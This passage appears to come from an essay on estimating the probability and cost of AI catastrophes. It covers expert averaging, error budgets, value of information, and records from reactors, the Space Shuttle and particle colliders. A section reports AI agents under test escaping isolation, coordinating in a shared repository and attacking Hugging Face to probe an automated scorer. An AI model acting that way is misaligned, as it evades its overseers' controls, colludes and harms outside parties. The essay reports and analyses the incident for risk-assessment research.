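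The ordinary average is right if each expert describes a different way the world might be and the analyst thinks the two equally likely. The chance of catastrophe is then half of 10% plus half of almost nothing, or about 5%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts estimate the same quantity and each is off by a random factor, because overestimates and underestimates then tend to cancel.

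A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament, excluded forecasts of zero. Each of the four extinction questions had between five and ten of them, mostly from superforecasters, so the exclusion removed the most optimistic answers. Replacing zeros with a small number is also a problem, because the choice of number is arbitrary and affects the result. If nine experts say 1% and one says zero, replacing the zero with one in a million gives a geometric mean of 0.4%, and replacing it with one in a trillion gives 0.1%.

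For a decision about expected loss, the ordinary average is usually better, for the same reason that the mean is usually better than the median. But if the individual estimates tend to be too high for rare events, their average will be too, so the analyst should also report those estimates and their geometric mean.

### An error budget

An error budget lists each source of error with an estimate of how much it could change the result. The analyst changes one source at a time and reruns the calculation. Here is a budget for the preprint's estimate of 12.8%.

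| Source of error | How to measure it | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Repeat the run with new random numbers | Standard error of about 0.04 points |
| Inner-loop bias | Double the number of inner draws | None, because the inner probability has a formula |
| Surrogate | Run long simulations of the full risk model at selected inputs | None, because there is no surrogate |
| Input spread | Widen the ranges, switch experts and let inputs move together | About 6% to 23% if the existing ranges move together |
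| Dependence between barriers | Add common causes, try several copulas and calculate bounds | 0 to 39% at the average inputs |

Quadrupling the number of draws would halve the sampling error to 0.02 points and leave the rest of the table unchanged. Better evidence on whether the barriers fail together could narrow the range by many points.

Errors in small probabilities are easier to express as factors. Suppose the typical error is a factor of 1.1 from sampling, 10 from the inputs and 30 from dependence. If the errors are independent, the square of the total error's logarithm is the sum of the squares of their logarithms, which gives a total factor of about 61. Removing the sampling error leaves the total at about 61, while removing the input error reduces it to 30 and removing the dependence error reduces it to 10. This rule suits random errors, so the analyst should correct any known bias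 before combining the rest.

The same approach can rank individual inputs. In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, changing all the base probabilities together moved the result by 36% to 40%, compared with about 10% for alignment techniques and 4% for access controls. But an input can look unimportant just because its assumed range is too narrow, so the analyst should check the ranges before using the ranking.

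### What better information is worth

The largest error doesn't always deserve the most effort, because reducing it may not change any decision. Value of information measures how much better a decision would be, on average, if the analyst learned an input first. Let U(d, θ) be the net benefit of decision d when the inputs are θ, and let φ be the input that research could reveal. The value of learning φ exactly is

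E[max over d of E[U(d, θ) | φ]] − max over d of E[U(d, θ)]

The first term is the average benefit of choosing after learning φ, and the second is the benefit of choosing now.

In the running example, a catastrophe costs $10 billion and has an uncertain yearly probability q, with a median of 0.1% and a mean of 1.2%. Suppose a safeguard would halve q for one year and cost $50 million. Buying it now prevents an expected loss of about $60 million, for an expected net benefit of about $10 million. But the safeguard is worth its cost only if q is above 1%, which has a probability of 16%. Someone who knew q would buy it only in those cases, and their net benefit, averaged over all possible values of q, would be about $46 million. Learning q before deciding is therefore worth about $35 million.

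If the safeguard cost only $1 million, learning q would be worth about $150,000. The uncertainty about q would be the same, but the safeguard would be worth buying for most plausible values of q, so learning q would rarely change the decision, and changing it would save little.

The first term in the formula is a nested expectation. If the inner average has no formula, an outer loop draws φ, and an inner loop draws the remaining inputs to estimate the benefit of each decision. Noise in the inner loop makes research look too valuable, because taking the maximum tends to select a decision whose benefit was overestimated. For example, if two decisions always have equal expected benefits, information is worthless. But if each inner average has an independent error with a standard deviation of $10 million, the simulation would estimate the value of information at about $5.6 million. Using the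 same inner draws for both decisions can cancel much of this noise. Multilevel simulation also suits the problem, because the maximum is continuous even though it has a kink.

Murray and colleagues recommend choosing experiments by their value of information. They suggest looking for the inputs whose uncertainty most affects the upper end of the risk estimate and those on which experts disagree most. Both criteria help make a shortlist, but neither shows whether an experiment's result would change the decision, so the analyst still needs the calculation above to choose from the shortlist.

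### Inputs that go out of date

Some inputs are reasonable when the analyst chooses them but become wrong later. For its results on the AI models of October 2025, SaferAI assumed that attackers have a model that can solve 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. In May 2024, GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of Cybench, so the best score more than quadrupled in 17 months. AI models have since exceeded the October 2025 scores too, so SaferAI's $103 million figure for ransomware applies to attackers with outdated tools.

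Updating the score works only until AI models solve the whole benchmark. The highest setting in SaferAI's risk model represents an AI model that can do every task in the benchmark, so the risk model would give the same expected loss for any more capable AI model. For this reason, Murray and colleagues choose benchmarks that AI models haven't yet solved. Once AI models solve those, the researchers will have to find new benchmarks and ask experts to estimate the inputs again.

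The figures for a world without AI also become outdated. Most of SaferAI's figures come from the few years before attackers widely used AI. Jackson and colleagues expect such data to become harder to collect as AI becomes part of ordinary attacks.

Small changes in the inputs compound when a risk model multiplies the probabilities of many steps. If an attack requires six independent steps and the chance of success at each rises from 10% to 15%, the attack becomes about 11 times as likely to succeed. An analyst can include the error from outdated inputs in the error budget by recording the date of each input, estimating how quickly its value has changed, and projecting it forward to the date of the decision. If the projection would change the decision, the analyst needs to re-estimate the input first.

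## Causes left out of the model and the record of past risk calculations

Better inputs don't help if a risk model leaves out the way a catastrophe happens or relies on a wrong theory. When the calculated probability is very small, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the calculation. The records of nuclear power and the Space Shuttle give some idea of how far off such calculations can be.

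### Allowing for a flawed argument

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Since the argument is either sound or flawed, the rules of probability give

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

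The report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total probability, and the case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure.

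The correction matters much less when the calculated probability is high. With the same two figures, the preprint's 12.8% estimate for losing control of AI would stay at 12.8%. If the preprint's argument instead had a 50% chance of being flawed, and the probability of losing control given a flaw were 1%, the estimate would fall to 6.9%. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt can move an estimate either way. It usually raises a tiny estimate because almost any alternative is higher.

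"Probing the Improbable" divides possible flaws in a risk estimate into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

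No one has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use evidence from other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers in one database, but in one statistical model the rate would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. About 1% to 2% of drug administrations in hospitals had a dose error. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained mistakes, mostly from rounding or copying. Audits of working spreadsheets have found errors in around 88% of them.

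Most of these mistakes wouldn't turn a safe experiment into a catastrophe. An analyst needs the rate of errors large enough to change the conclusion, which must be lower than the rate of all errors. The retraction rate is a closer estimate, but it leaves out serious errors that nobody has noticed. A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw is therefore plausible for a careful argument, though nobody has measured it.

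### The safety of particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might create "strange matter", which would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. An influential analysis with about 30 steps put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

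Five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. Part of the evidence was that natural collisions hadn't destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be here to observe it. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so in this case fixing the flaw didn't raise the estimate.

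The argument about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, run by the European laboratory CERN, changed several times (Johnson 2017, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*). In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider could. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate, but the next year a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned whether they would. CERN then commissioned a new analysis, which appeared in 2008 and relied partly on observations of dense stars.

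The conclusion stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. Johnson thinks this pattern could be a sign of research aimed at a desired result, and notes that the reviewers had close ties to CERN. But the 2008 analysis did strengthen the argument by giving several separate reasons for safety, so that if one failed, another might still hold.

Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 1 in a million. But if both rely on the same assumption, and it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are flawed is at least 1 in 10,000. A second argument therefore helps most when it comes from different people using different data and theory.

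### The probability given a flaw

The main objection to the formula is that P(X|not A) is a guess. In the one-in-a-billion example, with the chance of a flaw fixed at 0.1%, the answer depends almost entirely on that guess.

| Probability of catastrophe given a flaw | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
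| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Ord and colleagues agree that we have very little idea how probable a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider would be given a flaw, so they instead calculate how low that probability would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think anyone claiming a figure that low needs to argue for it.

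A natural starting point is the probability a well-informed person would have given the event before reading the argument. For some events this probability is tiny. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel. The formula is worrying only when someone has described a way the harm could happen.

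They also apply it to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the correct figure is one in a million. The overall probability is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The formula is therefore more useful for showing the limits of what an argument can support than for producing a new estimate. An analyst who reports a probability of one in a billion has to defend the quality of the argument as rigorously as the number.

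### Nuclear reactors since 1975

Nuclear power has one of the longest records for checking such calculations. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. Fault trees trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while event trees trace an initial failure forward to its possible outcomes. The study's widely quoted estimate, based on two American plants, was about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

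The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect about one core melt. Cores have melted in three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the expected number were one, the chance of three or more would be about 8%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors as a whole. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are compatible with a rate anywhere from one per 2,300 reactor-years to one per 32,000.

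The comparison also depends on which reactor melts we count. Chernobyl had a Soviet design very different from the two plants in the study, so it is a poor test of the study's estimate. Partial melts in a few early and gas-cooled reactors would add to the total. Three cores melted at Fukushima, and counting each one brings the number of melted reactors to five. If these were independent, the chance of five or more would be only 0.4%. But one tsunami disabled the cooling of all three Fukushima reactors, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

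Parts of the study were useful even though its estimate of total risk was so uncertain. In it, small leaks and human error accounted for more of the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had been regulators' main concern. The accident at Three Mile Island began as a minor fault, a valve stuck open, and operators made it worse by misreading what was happening.

AI risk models may do worse than reactor risk models. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers can usually specify how a reactor might fail, but this is harder for an AI system because it has general abilities and works in open-ended settings.

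### The Space Shuttle

*Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that when NASA first launched the Space Shuttle in 1981, it assured the public that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747. Before the Challenger disaster in January 1986, officials regularly put the odds of disaster at 1 in 100,000 flights, according to the New York Times (2005). The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, wrote that NASA exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy" and found that working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100.

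The 24 successful flights before Challenger's last one could do little to settle the disagreement between engineers and management. At the engineers' risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights is 79%, and at management's 1 in 100,000 it is almost 100%. The accident was much stronger evidence. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at the engineers' figure and 0.025% at management's, so a loss was about 900 times as likely if the engineers were right.

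By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million, which in practice rules out that estimate. At a risk of 1 in 100, the chance would have been 39%. But if the risk was the same on every flight, the record is compatible with any risk from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. A few accidents are enough to show that an estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but not that it is wrong by a factor of two.

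*Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA analysts used what they had learned over 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk of earlier ones. According to collectSPACE, the analysts concluded that the Shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight. They estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for that flight and 1 in 90 near the end, so even the engineers' 1 in 100 was probably much too optimistic for the early flights. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme, said that "there was no way to know at the time".

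These retrospective figures are also calculations, and the flight record is only a weak check on them. If each of the first 25 flights had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, there would be a 27% chance of at most one loss, so the estimate is plausible.

The same pattern appears in other rockets. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles have failed far more often in early flights than analysts predicted. The usual calculation describes a mature vehicle, after engineers have used tests and flights to find and fix many of its faults. AI developers release new models every few months, so a model may be replaced before its developers have found and fixed many of its faults.

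Risk calculations for the Space Shuttle, like those for reactors, helped engineers decide what to fix. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) describes their use in identifying the main contributors to risk and helping managers reduce it. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) describes how such methods gradually gained acceptance at NASA. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that about 15% of the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failure. Inspectors could use that result without knowing the total risk. But the estimate covered only the tiles, and Columbia broke up in 2003 after foam damaged a different part of its heat shield, a carbon panel on the edge of the wing.

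The risk calculations for reactors and the Shuttle show that a calculation can be wrong by a large factor and still identify which parts of a system need attention. These cases don't show how large the typical error is, because people remember the calculations that accidents discredited.

### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Analysts can leave fewer causes out of a model by searching for them systematically. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this for AI by having one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each.

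The idea builds on an exercise the US government requires of insurers. In one version, each insurer has to estimate its losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, at a given time and with a given wind. No such attack has happened, so insurers can't base their estimates on past claims.

Carpenter and colleagues treat catastrophic losses as a compound Poisson process. Catastrophes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a random loss Z. The total loss by time t is

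X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far. If the average loss per catastrophe is ξ, the expected loss per year is λξ. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Each new scenario moves a catastrophe from the last group into the imagined group, where underwriters can estimate λ and ξ. An agency then adds the result to the total, publishes it and commissions another scenario.

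They compare this with an analyst who doesn't write scenarios but would still notice a given risk with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate is wrong by (π − 1)λξ. For example, a scenario that happens once in 200 years and costs $40 billion has an expected loss of $200 million a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of noticing it would underestimate that loss by $150 million on average.

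Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, but this result assumes that those errors average to zero. Real estimates of rare events may well be biased upward. If the underwriters put the expected loss in the example at $600 million, the error is $400 million, twice the error from ignoring the scenario. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and the underwriters independent, which could help if people tend to overrate scenarios they invented themselves.

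Underwriters need detailed scenarios to estimate the damage from an attack, but the probability of a bomb on one particular corner at 11 a.m. is practically zero. They need the rate of all similar attacks instead, which requires deciding which attacks count as similar. If two scenarios overlap, adding their expected losses counts some of the risk twice.

Writing more scenarios can't show people how much they have missed. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who have speculated a lot may become overconfident that they have missed little. One way to represent the missing causes is a "leak" term, the probability that an attack succeeds by a route not in the risk model. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero. Suppose an attack has two known routes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. If the leak is 10 in a million, the total is about 12 in a million rather than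 2. The value of the leak is a guess, like the probability given a flaw, but leaving it out is equivalent to guessing that it is zero.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

When SaferAI published its method in December 2025, Murray and colleagues acknowledged that they had favoured scenarios with historical precedents. Experts had told them that AI might create entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with an AI worm, but they judged that such scenarios were likely "a fairly small part of the risk universe" over the next 12 months.

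Seven months later, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR sent two staff members and a contractor to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had been testing agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, which requires each agent to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden string. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

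OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages in a shared software repository. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents could already work out the hidden strings, but wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

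SaferAI's published cyber scenarios cannot represent an attack that AI agents start during a company's own test. The scenarios begin with a number of human attackers who choose to commit a crime, so wider ranges for the existing inputs would not have covered this case.

The incident is strong evidence about how often AI agents attack without a human attacker's instructions. Suppose an analyst had considered two rates equally likely, one such attack a century and one a year. At least one attack within a year is about 64 times as likely under the higher rate, so the analyst should now be about 98% confident in that rate. The actual update should be smaller, because "a novel scenario" is a broad category and people choose their examples after the fact, though Murray and colleagues had named AI agents as possible attackers before the incident.

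One event is much weaker evidence about their judgement, which concerned the share of risk rather than the number of incidents. That share depends on expected losses. Novel attacks would need an expected loss of about $10 million a year to equal even a tenth of the $103 million that SaferAI calculated for its ransomware scenario. METR investigated the agents' behaviour but not the cost of the attack, so its findings can't show whether novel attacks reach that level. Even if this attack cost little, the expected loss from novel attacks could still reach $10 million a year, because most of it could come from a rarer and much worse attack.

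The details of the incident are a reason not to rely on imagination alone. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists several things that were unexpected. Cotra had assumed that only a few agents were involved and that they wanted to steal the answers. People had long imagined AI agents escaping their limits and working together, but someone estimating the expected cost of that scenario beforehand could easily have got the scale and the motive wrong.

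Cotra also thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is one investigator's judgement about the direction of change, and the incident doesn't provide a probability of takeover.

### Whether to use such numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they say that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or with a reliable theory. Astronomers can use both to forecast asteroid impacts, since they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasts of extinction from AI have neither basis, so they rely on personal judgement, and in the 2022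 forecasting tournament those judgements differed by a factor of more than 100.

They think a good track record wouldn't help much. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that this forecaster scores worse by one standard measure, and around a trillion by another.

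Those numbers are so large because nearly all the events in the example are common. A test using rare events would work much faster. If a forecaster gave a probability of 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happened, the rule of three would suggest that 1% was too high. Distinguishing one in a million from one in a thousand would still take thousands of events, and skill at predicting these events might not carry over to AI catastrophes.

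They also argue that for restrictions on AI development to be legitimate, a government should be able to explain where its risk estimate came from, because the restrictions burden people who may reasonably reject that estimate. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one.

An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make predictions, but less clearly. When Narayanan and Kapoor say some restrictions are likely to increase the risk, they rely on an implicit model that others can't examine. Readers also interpret words such as "unlikely" differently, while explicit probabilities let people see where they disagree and how new evidence should change their views.

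An example in the reply unintentionally shows this advantage of numerical estimates. Someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, but says such an attack would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes 1 in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have found that mistake if the person had just said "very unlikely". However, consistent numbers can still be wrong, and a government official who hears "10%" may not realise how little evidence supports it.

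Aryeh Englander, commenting on the original essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, argued that if the risk is so hard to estimate, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that a robust policy should work well whether the risk is high or low. Another commenter argued that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. A single probability of catastrophe doesn't show that, especially since it already includes a guess about what governments and companies will do.

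A policymaker can avoid part of the dispute by calculating how high the risk would have to be to justify a particular policy. In the running example, the $50 million safeguard was worth buying only if q was above 1%, so a sceptic who puts q at 1 in 10,000 and a worried expert who puts it at 5% would have to argue about the probability. If the safeguard cost $100,000, it would be worth buying for any q above 1 in 50,000, and both should support it.
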